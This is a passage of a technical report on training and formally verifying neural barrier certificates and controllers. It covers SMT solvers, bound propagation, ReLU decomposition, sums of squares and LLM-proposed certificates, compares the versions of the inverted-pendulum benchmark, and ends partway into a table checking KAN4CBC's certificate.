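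That test is favourable because a short formula generated the data. A barrier only has to satisfy inequalities, so there is no reason to expect a trained one to consist of sines and powers. Replacing its splines with such functions is then an approximation that changes both B and its gradient.

KAN4CBC prunes the network and replaces its splines with formulas only in the first round. If dReal, the solver it uses, finds a state that violates a condition, the tool adds samples around that state and trains again. Later training can adjust the constants in the formulas but can't change a sine to a square. This was enough on all eight test problems. The pendulum passed in the first round, while a system with five variables took 187 rounds.

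### What the proof covers

The final certificate is a proof about two formulas, one for the barrier and one for the controller, which have replaced the splines. The proof does not cover the trained spline network, so an engineer who wants the guarantee has to run the controller formula on the machine. The certificate could also cover that network if its output stayed close enough to the formula's, as with the ellipse's tolerance of 0.12, but someone would first have to bound the difference at every state on the boundary.

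Zhang and colleagues replace the splines because they consider them hard to verify. Between two knots a cubic spline is an ordinary cubic polynomial, so their argument that a B-spline has no explicit expression because a recursion generates it is not quite right. Splines are hard to verify because they create so many cases. In a [2, 5, 1] network, each of the two inputs and each of the five hidden sums can lie in any of five intervals, which gives up to 5⁷ = 78,125 combinations, each with a different expression for B. Many combinations never occur, but the solver has to rule them out. The flow condition also involves the controller, which has cases of its own. A formula built from sines and powers is a single expression for the whole domain, and the ones published for the pendulum take only a few lines.

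### Sines and cosines from the start

A KAN whose learned functions already have explicit formulas needs no replacement step. In 2025 Zhang, Xu and colleagues, in *Formal Synthesis of Barrier Certificates Using Fourier Kolmogorov-Arnold Network*, built barriers this way for systems without a control input. Each connection carries a sum of sines and cosines:

φ(x) = a1 cos(x) + b1 sin(x) + a2 cos(2x) + b2 sin(2x) + …

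The grid size sets the number of frequencies, and the experiments use only one, so each function is a single wave with a period of 2π. Training can change the wave's height and shift but not its shape. The solver receives the trained network itself, so the proof covers that exact network.

The tool KAN4BC found a certificate for all seven test problems. Fossil 2.0, run with five different activation functions and networks of the same shape, solved six of them with at least one activation. It failed with all five on a system with two variables whose initial and unsafe sets each combine a disc and two boxes. With its best activation, Fossil was faster on two problems, taking 125 seconds against KAN4BC's 266 on an aircraft model and 7 seconds against 300 on a problem with four variables. KAN4BC was faster on the other four by three seconds or less. Its main advantage is therefore that users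 don't have to guess a good activation function. An ordinary spline KAN failed on both the disc-and-box problem and the aircraft model, which suggests that splines can be hard to train as well as to verify.

If dReal keeps finding violations, for example for ten rounds, KAN4BC switches to a second check. As in the earlier argument about tolerances on a grid, a margin at the samples and a bound on how fast B changes together prove the condition on the initial set. Similar reasoning covers the unsafe set, but the flow condition also needs a bound on how fast the gradient changes. Zhang and colleagues state that the reasoning covers both conditions, but their check lacks this bound. The gap probably did not affect the results, since all seven problems finished within four rounds.

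### Keeping the splines and bounding the error

When a spline is replaced by a formula, nobody measures the resulting error. Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions*, replace each learned function with connected straight-line segments and track the largest gap between the two. A bound on the simplified network's output, widened to account for these gaps, also holds for the original Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN).

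The method has four steps:

1. For each learned function, find the best approximation with one piece, two pieces and so on, and record the error of each.
2. Work out how strongly an error in each function can affect the output. If a function with an error of 0.01 feeds into one whose slope is at most 3 and whose own error is 0.02, the combined error is at most 0.02 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.05.
3. Divide a fixed total number of pieces among the functions so that the bound on the output error is as small as possible. This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable items under a weight limit.
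4. Pass the result to an optimiser that handles yes-or-no choices, here which piece each function is on, and let it find the smallest and largest possible outputs.

They compared this optimised division with giving every function the same number of pieces. With an average of five pieces per function and inputs within 0.01 of 0, the optimised division gave tighter bounds on 10 of 13 networks, which had between 20 and about 22,000 parameters. It gave looser bounds on two. A network with 53,000 parameters was too large for the optimiser in nearly every run.

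The bounds are still far too loose for a barrier. One of the networks approximates the product xy, which varies by only 0.0002 over that range of inputs, yet the bounds on its output were about 0.95 apart. For comparison, the hand-built ellipse has a margin of 0.0365 at the worst corner of the initial box. More pieces would narrow the bounds but also slow the optimiser.

This work falls short of a barrier proof in two other ways. It bounds a network's output, which could establish the signs of B on the initial and unsafe sets, but the flow condition depends on the gradient. The experiments used KANs with Gaussian bumps instead of B-splines and measured the gaps at only 1,000 points per function. Schwartz and colleagues derived a correction for the error between those points but left it out of the program because it looked negligible in the cases they checked.

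### Barriers made of flat pieces

The proof gets easier if B is made of flat pieces. In two dimensions, one divides the domain into triangles (a triangulation) and chooses a value of B at each corner. Over each triangle, B is the flat surface through the three corner values. The result is a spline of degree 1, which a ReLU network can represent exactly.

A linear function on a triangle takes its largest value at a corner, so an inequality between linear functions holds on the whole triangle if it holds at the three corners. The barrier conditions therefore become a finite list of constraints. Training only penalises violations at samples, but here an optimiser has to satisfy every constraint exactly, so no separate solver has to check the result.

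Samanipour and Poonawala (2024), in *Invariant Set Estimation for Piecewise Affine Dynamical Systems*, used this idea in continuous time for systems whose closed-loop equations are also linear on each cell. They impose the exponential version of the flow condition at every corner of every cell, and fix its rate in advance so that the unknown values of B appear only linearly. They also require B to be positive on the whole edge of the domain, which is one way to handle trajectories that leave and come back. The objective is to put as many corners as possible on the safe side. If no valid B exists for the current cells, the program splits some of them and tries again.

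This kind of barrier has a kink wherever two cells meet, so it has no gradient there. Samanipour and Poonawala impose the condition at each shared corner once for every neighbouring cell, using that cell's gradient. A trajectory that leaves a shared edge either enters one of the cells or runs along the edge, and the condition already covers both cases.

One of their examples is a pendulum with a gravity term of sin(x1) and a motor limited to 1.5. They replaced its equations with a ReLU network of eight neurons, trained on 10,000 samples, so that the motion is linear within each cell. The search started with 34 cells, ended with 680, and took 10.3 seconds. The proof applies to the ReLU model, and they did not bound its difference from the true sine. For a system with four variables, the search ended with 17,689 cells after 48 minutes.

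Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, need no equations at all. They work in discrete time, where kinks do no harm because no condition uses a gradient. Their data are single steps, each recording a state, an input and the next state, and the sampled states are the corners of the triangles. At each corner they require

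B(next state) < γ · B(state) − b · L · c

Here b is the steepest slope of B, L bounds how fast the next state can change with the current state and input, and c is the largest distance between two corners of the triangle, measured over both states and inputs. The last term covers the states inside the triangle, where the program has no data.

The program solves for γ together with B, and γ can differ from triangle to triangle. Where B is negative, a γ close to 0 lets B rise almost to 0 in one step. Where B is positive, a large γ means the condition hardly restricts the next state, which is appropriate because nothing has to hold for states outside the safe set.

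The product of the unknowns γ and B makes the problem non-convex, as in Prajna's search with an unknown m. This program solves a series of convex problems, each starting from the previous solution. It first allows violations and shrinks them until none are left. B is then proved, and further rounds enlarge the safe set. The series always settles, but it may leave violations that it cannot remove.

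Strong and colleagues tried three systems with two variables:

| System | Sampled steps | Rounds to the first valid barrier | Further rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no input | 441 | 34 | 9,966 |
| Nonlinear, no input | 10,201 | 12 | 66 |
| Linear with an input | 9,261 | 10 | 13 |

On the nonlinear system, the safe set was larger than the best one obtained from a simple Lyapunov function, x1² + x2². On the system with an input, the safe set came close to the largest set that any controller could keep invariant.

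The correction term limits the method to sets where the motion carries boundary states inward. In the nonlinear example, L is 4.05 and the samples are 0.02 apart, so c is about 0.028. If the slope of B is at most 1, a state on the boundary has to land at least 0.11 inside the safe set in one step, in a domain 2 units wide. A denser grid shrinks the correction but adds triangles, whose number grows quickly with each extra variable. Standard ways of building a triangulation become difficult above six variables, although recent ones handle up to 17.

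## How is a trained candidate proved?

Training ends with a candidate that meets the conditions at the sample states. A proof has to rule out violations at all the other states too, and the usual approach is to search for one. A state can violate the conditions in three ways:

1. The state is in X_I and B > 0.
2. The state is in X_U and B ≤ 0.
3. The state is in X_D, B = 0 and the Lie derivative of B is at least 0.

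These are the exact negations of the strict versions of the three conditions. If no state satisfies any of them, the candidate is a barrier certificate.

SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers run such searches. A solver takes a formula and returns "unsat" if no state satisfies it, or "sat" and a state that does. If the hand-built ellipse uses 0.15 instead of 0.19, the initial-set query has the solution x1 = x2 = π/15, where B is 0.0035. With 0.19, all three queries are unsat.

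When B is a network, a program writes it as a formula with the trained weights as plain numbers, then derives a formula for its gradient. The flow query multiplies that gradient by the equations of motion, which include the controller network's formula.

### The loop in Fossil 2.0

A violating state also shows where training fell short. Fossil 2.0, the tool by Edwards and colleagues, uses it in a counterexample loop:

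1. A learner trains the networks on a finite set of sample states.
2. A translator turns the trained networks into formulas.
3. A verifier sends the negated conditions to one of three solvers, Z3, dReal or CVC5.
4. If every query is unsat, the program stops and returns the proved certificate.
5. Otherwise it adds the violating states to the samples and trains again.

The user supplies the equations of motion twice, once as code that processes batches of numbers and once in symbolic form for the solver. The proof covers only the symbolic version, so an error in the numerical version can waste training time but cannot produce a false certificate.

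For the pendulum with the hand-written controller, one violating state can help training correct a candidate. Suppose the learner proposes the disc B = x1² + x2² − 0.2, which meets the strict conditions except at the two boundary states where the rod is momentarily still. The flow query returns one of them, (0.447, 0). If this state is added to the samples and the tolerance is small and positive, training can tilt the disc as described earlier, and B = x1² + 0.2x1x2 + x2² − 0.2 would be enough. Its Lie derivative is −(0.2x1² + 0.2x1x2 + 1.8x2²), which is negative everywhere except at the upright resting state, and the other two queries stay unsat.

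The activation function affects which solver can check the candidate. Neurons that square their input make B a polynomial, which suits Z3. Sigmoid and tanh neurons, and the sine in the pendulum's equations, need a solver such as dReal that handles exponentials and trigonometric functions.

The loop may never end, so Edwards and colleagues limited it to 25 rounds in their barrier tests. They ran each test ten times. On a system with three variables and one input, a barrier with 15 tanh neurons passed in nine of the ten runs, after 12 seconds on average. On a system with eight variables and no input, the loop succeeded in seven runs and averaged 124 seconds, even though B was only a linear function because its neurons had linear activations. The solver took about 81 percent of the average time on the first system and about 75 percent on the second.

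### What dReal's answers mean

dReal searches for a violating state by dividing the domain into boxes. It bounds each formula over a box, discards the box if the bounds show that no state in it can satisfy the query, and otherwise shrinks or splits it. If it discards every box, it returns "unsat", which is a proof. If some box survives until it is very small, dReal stops and returns "delta-sat".

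Delta-sat is a weaker answer than sat because it means only that some state satisfies the query when every inequality and equation may be off by up to a small number δ. For example, the flow query becomes |B| ≤ δ with a Lie derivative of at least −δ. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats delta-sat as inconclusive.

A reported counterexample can be spurious when a condition holds by less than δ. For example, the ellipse with the constant 0.1536 is only just large enough to cover the initial box. B is −0.00007 at the worst corner, so the condition holds throughout the box. With δ = 0.001, the weakened query accepts any state in the box where B is at least −0.001, so dReal may return that corner. A δ of 0.00001 would rule out this counterexample, but dReal would have to use smaller boxes. In a counterexample loop, a spurious state does little harm because training on it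 pushes B further below 0 there.

A reported violation can often be confirmed as real. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2023) describes a candidate for an aircraft avoiding a tree trunk. dReal returned a state where B was −0.0033 in the sign convention used here, so the state was not exactly on the zero level set. But B was rising there at 1.30 under the given controller, far too fast for a small tolerance to explain. When the input is 0, B falls slowly at the same state. The fault lay in pairing the candidate with that controller, and the candidate passed as a control barrier function.

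### Why solvers slow down

The flow query is usually the hardest. A solver can quickly discard most boxes in the domain because B is clearly positive or clearly negative on them, but it has to bound the Lie derivative on every box that the zero level set passes through. If the pendulum's domain is cut into boxes 0.01 wide, about 350 of the 24,700 boxes touch the hand-built ellipse. Halving the width doubles that number. In a system with n variables, halving the width multiplies the number by 2^(n−1), which is 32 for six variables.

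The formulas also grow with the size of the networks. For a barrier with ten neurons and a controller with five, the pendulum's Lie derivative contains a sum of ten terms multiplied by a sum of six, which expands to 60 products. If the barrier has two layers of ten neurons, each entry of its gradient is a sum over 100 paths through the network. Each variable appears many times, and a solver that bounds the terms separately does not account for how they vary together.

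nncontroller sends its queries to iSAT3, another solver that works on boxes. It replaces the smooth Bent-ReLU with straight pieces to keep the formulas simple, which causes the gradient error discussed in connection with training. The proof still holds for the real network if the query allows for the gap between the curve and the pieces. But the solver may then report a violation that the real network does not have.

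Verification can slow abruptly as the network grows. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues ran dReal on the Darboux system, a standard two-variable polynomial test. dReal took 0.36 seconds for a barrier with 20 ReLU neurons and 1.27 seconds for one with 32, but had not finished after three hours for one with 64. Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2023), in *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*, put the practical limit for SMT at around 20 neurons in one or two hidden layers.

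### Bounding the network cell by cell

Branch and bound also divides the domain into cells, but it replaces exact reasoning about the formula with quick bounds on the network. Wang and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Cover the state space with coarse boxes.
2. On each box outside the permitted states, compute an upper bound on B in their sign convention, where B must be negative there.
3. On each box of permitted states, compute ranges for B, for its gradient and for the vector field. Combine the worst values into a bound on the flow inequality.
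4. Split every box on which a bound fails, and repeat until the bounds succeed or the boxes reach a minimum size.
5. Add the centres of any boxes that still fail to the training samples.

Splitting a cell tightens the bounds on the flow condition, as it did for the sign of B when training on whole sets. For example, the hand-built ellipse crosses the cell with x1 from 0.3 to 0.4 and x2 from 0 to 0.1. On this cell, the two entries of the gradient lie in [0.9, 1.3] and [0.3, 0.6], and those of the vector field lie in [0, 0.1] and [−0.5, −0.3]. The worst combination gives an upper bound of 1.3 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.04 on the Lie derivative, which is too high to prove the condition, although the true value is at most −0.09 on the whole cell. Cutting the cell into four squares lowers the bound to −0.025 or less on each, which proves the condition there.

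Because the bounds overestimate, a failed box does not show that the candidate is wrong. The method is sound but not complete, meaning it never accepts a bad candidate but may fail to prove a good one. On a pendulum with wider limits, the loop of training and bounding proved a network with 36 tanh neurons in 20 minutes. The same loop with an SMT solver in place of the bounds ran all 100 of its rounds in 89 minutes without a proof.

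The bounds on B come from CROWN, a linear bound propagation method. It encloses each activation function between two straight lines and passes the lines through the layers, so the final bounds are linear functions of the state. For example, bounding the two terms of ReLU(x) − 0.5x separately for x between −1 and 3 gives a range from −1.5 to 3.5. Over this interval, ReLU lies between the lines 0 and 0.75x + 0.75, so the expression lies between −0.5x and 0.25x + 0.75. The upper bound is now 1.5, which is exact, because the method combines the two terms in x before taking the maximum. The lower bound is still −1.5, although the expression is never negative. Splitting the interval at 0 makes both bounds exact, because ReLU is a straight line on each part.

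The flow condition also involves products, of one layer's slopes with the next and of the gradient with the vector field. Vertovec and colleagues bound these with linear expressions too. If a is at least a0 and b is at least b0, then (a − a0)(b − b0) cannot be negative, so

ab ≥ a0·b + a·b0 − a0·b0

The right-hand side is linear in a and b. Similar inequalities use the upper limits. A Taylor expansion with a guaranteed error bound also gives linear bounds on the equations of motion. The method divides the domain into triangles, or their higher-dimensional counterparts, because a linear function takes its extreme values at their corners. If the result for a cell is inconclusive, the method splits that cell along its longest edge.

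Vertovec and colleagues also run the check with the opposite bounds. If even the most favourable bound violates the condition at some state, that disproves the candidate. Some cells may need many splits before either check succeeds.

The bounds proved all six tanh networks tested, on systems with two to four variables. The largest network, with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, took 145 seconds. The slowest proof took 36 minutes and three million cells for a network with only two layers of 64 neurons, so proof time does not depend on network size alone. The comparison with dReal covered four of the networks. dReal proved two of them, in 635 and 1,820 seconds, compared with 1.7 and 5.8 seconds for the bounds, and timed out on the other two.

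*Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tightens the gradient bounds used in this procedure. The slope of tanh is 1 − tanh², which is largest at 0 and decreases on both sides. If a neuron's input lies between 1 and 2, its slope therefore lies between 0.071 and 0.420, and no straight-line approximation is necessary. The paper's tool, LightCROWN, uses these exact ranges to bound the gradient. On a drone model with six variables and a barrier with eight neurons, trained on deliberately difficult states, LightCROWN proved the condition on 92.8 percent of the boundary cells. Plain CROWN proved it on 37.5 percent and took longer. With ordinary training and a stricter flow condition, the two methods performed about equally.

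Even the highest rate in these comparisons, 99.3 percent, does not prove safety, because a trajectory can leave through a single unproved cell. LightCROWN finds the boundary cells by checking the sign of B at each cell's corners, which can miss some. For example, the function x1² + x2² − 0.01 is 0.07 at all four corners of the square with both variables between −0.2 and 0.2, yet its whole zero level set lies inside. The method assumes that B is close to monotonic within each cell. A bound on B over the whole cell would avoid that assumption.

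### Taking a ReLU network apart

As long as no neuron of a ReLU network switches on or off, B is a linear function and its gradient is constant. Zhang and colleagues used this in 2023 to check ReLU barriers exactly:

1. Cut the state space into boxes and keep those where bounds on B allow it to be 0.
2. List the on/off patterns that can occur in these boxes.
3. For each pattern, solve a linear program to find out whether its piece really contains a state with B = 0.
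4. On each piece that does, solve an optimisation problem to find a boundary state where no admissible input meets the flow condition.
5. Repeat the check where pieces meet.

Some of these problems are trivial. The pendulum's input acts only on the velocity, so if the motor's torque is unlimited, every piece with a nonzero slope in the velocity direction passes immediately.

The fifth step is needed because B has no gradient where pieces meet. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which every piece passes but the safe side is not invariant. The system is x1' = x1 + u and x2' = −x1 + 5x2, with an unlimited input u, and the candidate is B = |x1| + |x2| − 1, so the safe side is a diamond. On each of its four sides the input can push the state inward, because the slope of B in x1 is 1 or −1. But at the top corner, (0, 1), x2 grows at a rate of 5 whatever the input is, and any nonzero input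 also moves x1 away from 0, so the state leaves the diamond.

If the controller is fixed and continuous, checking only the sides would reveal this fault. Near the corner, B rises at about 5 + u on the right side and 5 − u on the left. These rates sum to 10, so at least one is positive for any u. The corner needs its own check only when the input can be chosen separately at each state, as with a control barrier function.

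The exact method reaches much larger networks than dReal. Its running times depend heavily on the number of state variables:

| System | State variables | ReLU neurons per layer | Exact method | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux | 2 | 32 | 0.3 s | 1.3 s |
| Darboux | 2 | 1,024 | 108 s | over 3 hours |
| Darboux | 2 | 512, 512 | 620 s | over 3 hours |
| Aircraft and tree trunk | 3 | 128 | 185 s | over 6 hours |
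| Aircraft and tree trunk | 3 | 64, 64 | 3.3 hours | over 6 hours |
| Spacecraft docking | 6 | 32, 32, 32 | 3.9 hours | not applicable |

Most of the time goes into listing the patterns. The spacecraft network had 207,405 of them.

Zhang and colleagues reduced this computation in 2024 with SEEV. It draws a line from a starting state to an unsafe one, finds a piece where B changes sign, and moves from there to neighbouring pieces by flipping one neuron at a time, so it does not search the whole grid. On each piece it first tries sufficient conditions that are quick to check, and it solves the full optimisation problem only where they fail. During training, an extra penalty discourages different on/off patterns at nearby boundary states. For one spacecraft network, the penalty cut the number of boundary pieces from 6,371 to 627 without shrinking the certified set. In one of the aircraft tests,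 the set shrank by about 6 percent.

SEEV took 22 seconds to prove a barrier with four layers of 16 neurons on a system with eight variables. The 2023 method had not finished after three hours. SEEV's conditions are exact, but the guarantee still relies on dReal to solve the remaining optimisation problems, so a condition that holds by only a small margin can still produce a spurious counterexample.

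*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for ReLU barriers. A program can check it with an SMT solver or an optimiser. Because the condition is necessary, a violation refutes the candidate, whereas a candidate that fails a merely sufficient condition may still be valid. Ren and colleagues believe theirs is the first method that can refute ReLU barrier certificates. The 2023 method and SEEV also return violating states, but for control barrier functions, where the control input is still free.

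### Sums of squares

If B and the equations of motion are polynomials, the sum-of-squares method can prove the conditions without dividing the domain at all. Anyone can confirm such a proof by multiplying out. The hand-built ellipse on the initial box is an example. Let r = π/15, so that r² − x1² and r² − x2² are at least 0 on the box. Then

−B = 2(r² − x1²) + 1.5(r² − x2²) + 0.5(x1 − x2)² + 0.0365

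Every term on the right is at least 0 on the box, so B is at most −0.0365 there, which proves the condition on the initial set. The flow condition is simpler to prove because the Lie derivative is −(x1² + x2²).

An optimiser finds such identities automatically. It writes the polynomial as zᵀQz, where z lists simple products of the variables, such as x1, x2 and x1x2, and Q is a matrix of unknown numbers. The polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when some Q has no negative eigenvalues, and finding one is a convex problem called a semidefinite program. The multipliers of r² − x1² and r² − x2², here 2 and 1.5, are also unknowns, and the coefficients of B can be too.

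The size of Q limits the method. For polynomials of degree 6, Q has 10 rows with two variables and 165 with eight. The method also doesn't determine which degree to try. Vertovec and colleagues note that the Darboux system reportedly has no barrier of this kind below degree 6, which is why it is a popular test for neural barriers. The optimiser works with floating-point numbers, so its identity holds only approximately. In the example, the spare 0.0365 would absorb small rounding errors, but a proof without such a margin may need exact arithmetic.

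The method applies to networks that square their inputs, provided that the controller and the machine are also polynomial. It does not apply directly to networks with tanh or ReLU neurons, because they are not polynomials.

### Certificates proposed by a language model

A language model can also supply the candidate, since the proof does not depend on where B came from. Cao and colleagues used BarrierBench, a 2025 collection of safety problems by Taheri and colleagues, as one of the sources for a larger benchmark. They list the BarrierBench paper among several whose proofs rely on shortcuts, such as replacing a sine or cosine with a polynomial approximation. Their own benchmark has 105 problems with exact conditions, 25 of which have five or more variables.

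The tool LLM2Cert uses a language model to propose a formula for the certificate and, if the system has an input, another for the controller. The tool lists the conditions to prove, tests them on samples, and then sends most of them to four SMT solvers with a limit of 30 seconds each. If a state violates a condition, the tool returns that state to the model, which proposes another candidate. If the solvers time out or return delta-sat, a language model writes a proof in a second stage using Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step.

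One example shows why the second stage helps. The system has two variables, a cosine in its equations and the whole plane as its domain. The model proposed the unit disc, with B = x1² + x2² − 1, and a controller that pushes both variables towards 0. The solvers proved three of the four conditions, including the limits on the input. They could not prove the flow condition, because Z3 and Yices do not support the cosine, dReal needs a bounded domain and cvc5 ran out of time. The third attempt in Lean succeeded. On the circle B = 0, the controller lowers B at a rate of at least 1, the cosine term can only lower it further, and the remaining terms raise it by at most 0.7, so B falls at a rate of at least 0.3.

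Cao and colleagues also proved in Lean that the conditions imply safety. The theorem in two of the papers on learned controllers could not pass that check, because it does not account for trajectories that leave the domain and come back.

LLM2Cert proved 81 of the 105 problems, or 77 percent. It proved 60 percent using only the model's first proposal, without feedback. SMT solvers alone did not prove every condition for 22 of the 81 certificates. These rates cover both stability and safety problems, so they are not success rates for barriers alone. The model also writes the controller, so the proof covers that formula, not an already trained network.

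## Which pendulum problem do the papers solve?

A proof holds only for one set of equations and boxes, and the papers that test on "the inverted pendulum" do not all use the same set. The version used so far in this report, with a 12-degree starting box and a 30-degree safe box, dates from 2025. It is based on an older version with much wider limits, and other groups have defined their own.

### How the boxes changed

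Zhu and colleagues let the rod start anywhere within 20 degrees and 20 degrees per second of upright rest, and they count it as fallen at 90 degrees or 90 degrees per second. At each time step in their model, the controller reads the state and holds its output constant, and the next state is the current one plus its rate of change times the step length (Euler's method). They also replace the sine with a Taylor polynomial. They call the 90-degree limit rather conservative and did not expect a well-trained network to break it.

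Zhao and colleagues cite that paper as the source of the pendulum they gave to nncontroller, but they kept only the starting box from its two boxes. Their safe box extends 30 degrees on each side and their domain 90, time is continuous, and the gravity term is 9.8(x1 − x1³/6). *Formal Synthesis of Safe Kolmogorov-Arnold Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* also cites Zhu and colleagues for KAN4CBC's pendulum. That pendulum has the same 30-degree safe box, but a smaller starting box (12 degrees) and domain (45 degrees), and it uses the exact sine in the gravity term.

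The table adds two pendulums from outside this line. Limits are in degrees and degrees per second, and u is the control input.

| Version | Rate of change of x2 | Start | Safe | Limit on u | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, 2019 | polynomial approximation | ±20 | ±90 | none stated | steps |
| nncontroller, 2020 | 9.8(x1 − x1³/6) + u | ±20 | ±30 | none stated | continuous |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 14.7 sin(x1) − 0.3x2 + 3u | no set | ±150 in angle, ±229 in velocity | ±12 | continuous |
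| KAN4CBC, 2025 | 9.8 sin(x1) + u | ±12 | ±30 | none stated | continuous |
| Invariant-set search, 2025 | 9.8 sin(x1) + u | no set | ±30 | ±10 | steps of 0.01 s |

In the version by Wang and colleagues, u is a torque on a uniform rod, and the term −0.3x2 is friction. A 1-kilogram, 1-metre rod turning about its end has a moment of inertia of 1/3, so a torque of 12 accelerates it at 36 radians per second squared. The last row is the pendulum in *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions*. Its safe box and physical constants match KAN4CBC's, but the proof is about a ReLU network with 64 neurons, trained on 2,000 samples to approximate the equations.

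It is harder to tell which pendulum problem two papers from 2026 solve. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced LightCROWN, give the pendulum's equation with a friction term but no values for the constants, the boxes or the motor limit. They also call the system linear, although the equation contains a sine. Rebuilding the problem requires their code.

Wooding and colleagues include a "physical pendulum" among their case studies but don't give the tool its equations. The tool works out the coefficients from one noise-free trajectory and a list of terms that may appear in the equations. For an inverted pendulum under a linear controller, the list could be x1, x2 and sin(x1), and three recorded steps could be enough. The trajectory would have to include some large angles, because sin(x1) and x1 are almost equal near upright, where gravity would be hard to distinguish from the controller's spring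 term.

### What makes a version harder

The gap between the starting box and the safe box matters most for the versions that have both. A single family of barriers can measure it:

B = x1² + 0.2x1x2 + x2² − c

Under the hand-written controller, the Lie derivative of B is negative everywhere except where the pendulum is upright and at rest, so the starting box sets the smallest possible c and the safe box sets the largest.

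| Boxes | Smallest c | Largest c |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues (20 and 90 degrees) | 0.268 | 2.44 |
| nncontroller (20 and 30 degrees) | 0.268 | 0.271 |
| KAN4CBC (12 and 30 degrees) | 0.097 | 0.271 |

Nncontroller's boxes leave a range about fifty times narrower than KAN4CBC's. Barriers of other shapes have more room, but any barrier for nncontroller's version must fit in the same thin gap between the boxes, and a small training error can push it into one of them.

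The outer edge of the domain doesn't affect whether the pendulum is safe, because the unsafe frame surrounds the safe box. It does affect the amount of work, because B has to be positive on the whole frame, and Nncontroller's frame has 6.4 times the area of KAN4CBC's.

Replacing the sine with x1 − x1³/6 helps solvers that handle only polynomials. The polynomial always makes gravity too weak, and the error in the acceleration is 0.003 radians per second squared at 30 degrees, 0.02 at 45 degrees and 0.74 at 90 degrees. This error hardly matters for nncontroller, since the flow condition applies only on the zero level set, which lies inside the 30-degree box. The approximation would be useless for the pendulum of Wang and colleagues, because the polynomial changes sign beyond 140 degrees and gravity in the model would push the rod back up.

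All these versions limit the velocity as well as the angle, and the rod usually reaches the velocity limit first. With the motor off, a rod that falls from rest near upright passes 30 degrees per second when it leans by 9.6 degrees. In the version by Wang and colleagues, it passes the velocity limit at about 66 degrees, well before the angle limit of 150 degrees.

A motor limit makes some states unsafe that an unlimited motor could rescue. A rod moving outward at the highest permitted speed could stop almost at once with an unlimited motor. With a motor limit of 10 and the 30-degree box, it needs about 1.5 degrees to stop. The rod in Wang and colleagues' paper needs about 17 degrees, even though its motor is much stronger relative to gravity, because its speed limit is nearly eight times as high. Their barrier therefore has to curve well inside the corners of the safe box.

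Without a starting set, even a tiny region around upright rest counts as a solution, so success is measured by the size of the region rather than by a yes-or-no answer. Wang and colleagues therefore compare sizes. Their proved region was larger than that of an earlier neural method, which started from a hand-picked safe set, and smaller than one computed on a fine grid. The grid method is expected to give a larger region, but its region was not proved, and 0.0064 percent of the test points violated the flow condition.

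Discrete time steps make the problem slightly harder. In continuous time, the hand-written rule without its brake term makes the state circle the target forever, so every disc around the target is invariant. Under Euler steps of 0.01 seconds, the state spirals outward by 0.5 percent per second, and none of these discs is invariant. The motor has a larger effect. With a motor limit of 10, one step can change the velocity by up to 0.15 radians per second, more than a quarter of the distance from the centre of the safe box to its edge, so a controller that brakes too hard near the boundary can overshoot.

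### Why the pendulum is popular, and what it cannot test

The pendulum is unstable. With the motor off, a small lean doubles about every 0.22 seconds, so a controller that does nothing fails. This makes the pendulum a fairer test than KAN4CBC's aircraft problem, where every controller is safe. The pendulum's equations also contain a sine, so each tool must either handle a function that is not a polynomial or use an openly stated approximation.

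With two variables, one plot can also show the whole certificate, and anyone can check it on a fine grid. Wang and colleagues tested theirs on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 points. The same spacing in six variables would require 10¹⁸ points.

The pendulum's small size is also its main weakness as a benchmark. In tests by Zhang and colleagues with ordinary training and the weakest flow condition, CROWN, LightCROWN and the older branch-and-bound method proved nearly the same share of the pendulum's boundary cells (91.1, 91.1 and 90.8 percent). On a drone with six variables, LightCROWN proved 71.2 percent and the other two proved 48.8 percent. The pendulum also needs less testing of network size, since Wang and colleagues used 36 neurons for it and two layers of 256 for a robot with four variables that has to steer around an obstacle.

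The motor also acts directly on the system's only acceleration, so a controller can cancel gravity and produce any motion. This is impossible on many machines, such as a cart that balances a pole, which has one motor for two moving parts.

Even nncontroller's narrow gap does not require a network. The rule that Zhu and colleagues extracted from theirs, −12.05x1 − 5.87x2, was meant for the 90-degree box. It also works for the 30-degree box in continuous time, and the barrier above with c = 0.27 proves it. Inside that box, 9.8 sin(x1) equals r·x1 for some r between 9.35 and 9.8, and the same is true of the polynomial gravity. With k = 12.05 − r, the Lie derivative is

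−0.2k x1² − (2k − 0.826) x1x2 − 11.54 x2²

This is negative away from the origin if (2k − 0.826)² is less than 9.232k, which holds for every k from 0.06 to 3.07. Here k lies between 2.25 and 2.70, so two coefficients and a quadratic are enough for the tightest boxes in the table. A learned certificate for the pendulum shows that a method runs from start to finish, but it is little evidence that the method can solve a problem with no short solution.

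The pendulum problem also has no obstacle inside its domain, and a certified trajectory never leaves the domain. The problem therefore cannot test how a method handles obstacles or trajectories that leave the domain and return.

### Checking KAN4CBC's certificate

KAN4CBC's barrier and controller are short enough to check by hand. After pruning and the replacement of splines by formulas, *Formal Synthesis of Safe Kolmogorov-Arnold Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* gives them as

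B = 0.726(0.038 − x1)² − 0.63(−x2 − 0.491)³ − 0.468(0.49x2 − 0.522(−x1 − 0.32)⁴ + 1)² + 0.275

u = 26.963(0.331 − x2)² + 9.01(0.345 − x2)² + 0.911(1 − 0.989x1)² + 4.147(1 − 0.984x1)² − 9.656

The values below come from evaluating these formulas. The printed coefficients have at most three decimals, so the results can reveal a large error but cannot replace the solver's proof.

| State (x1, x2) | What it is | B | Required |
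|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | upright and at rest | −0.112 | at most 0 |
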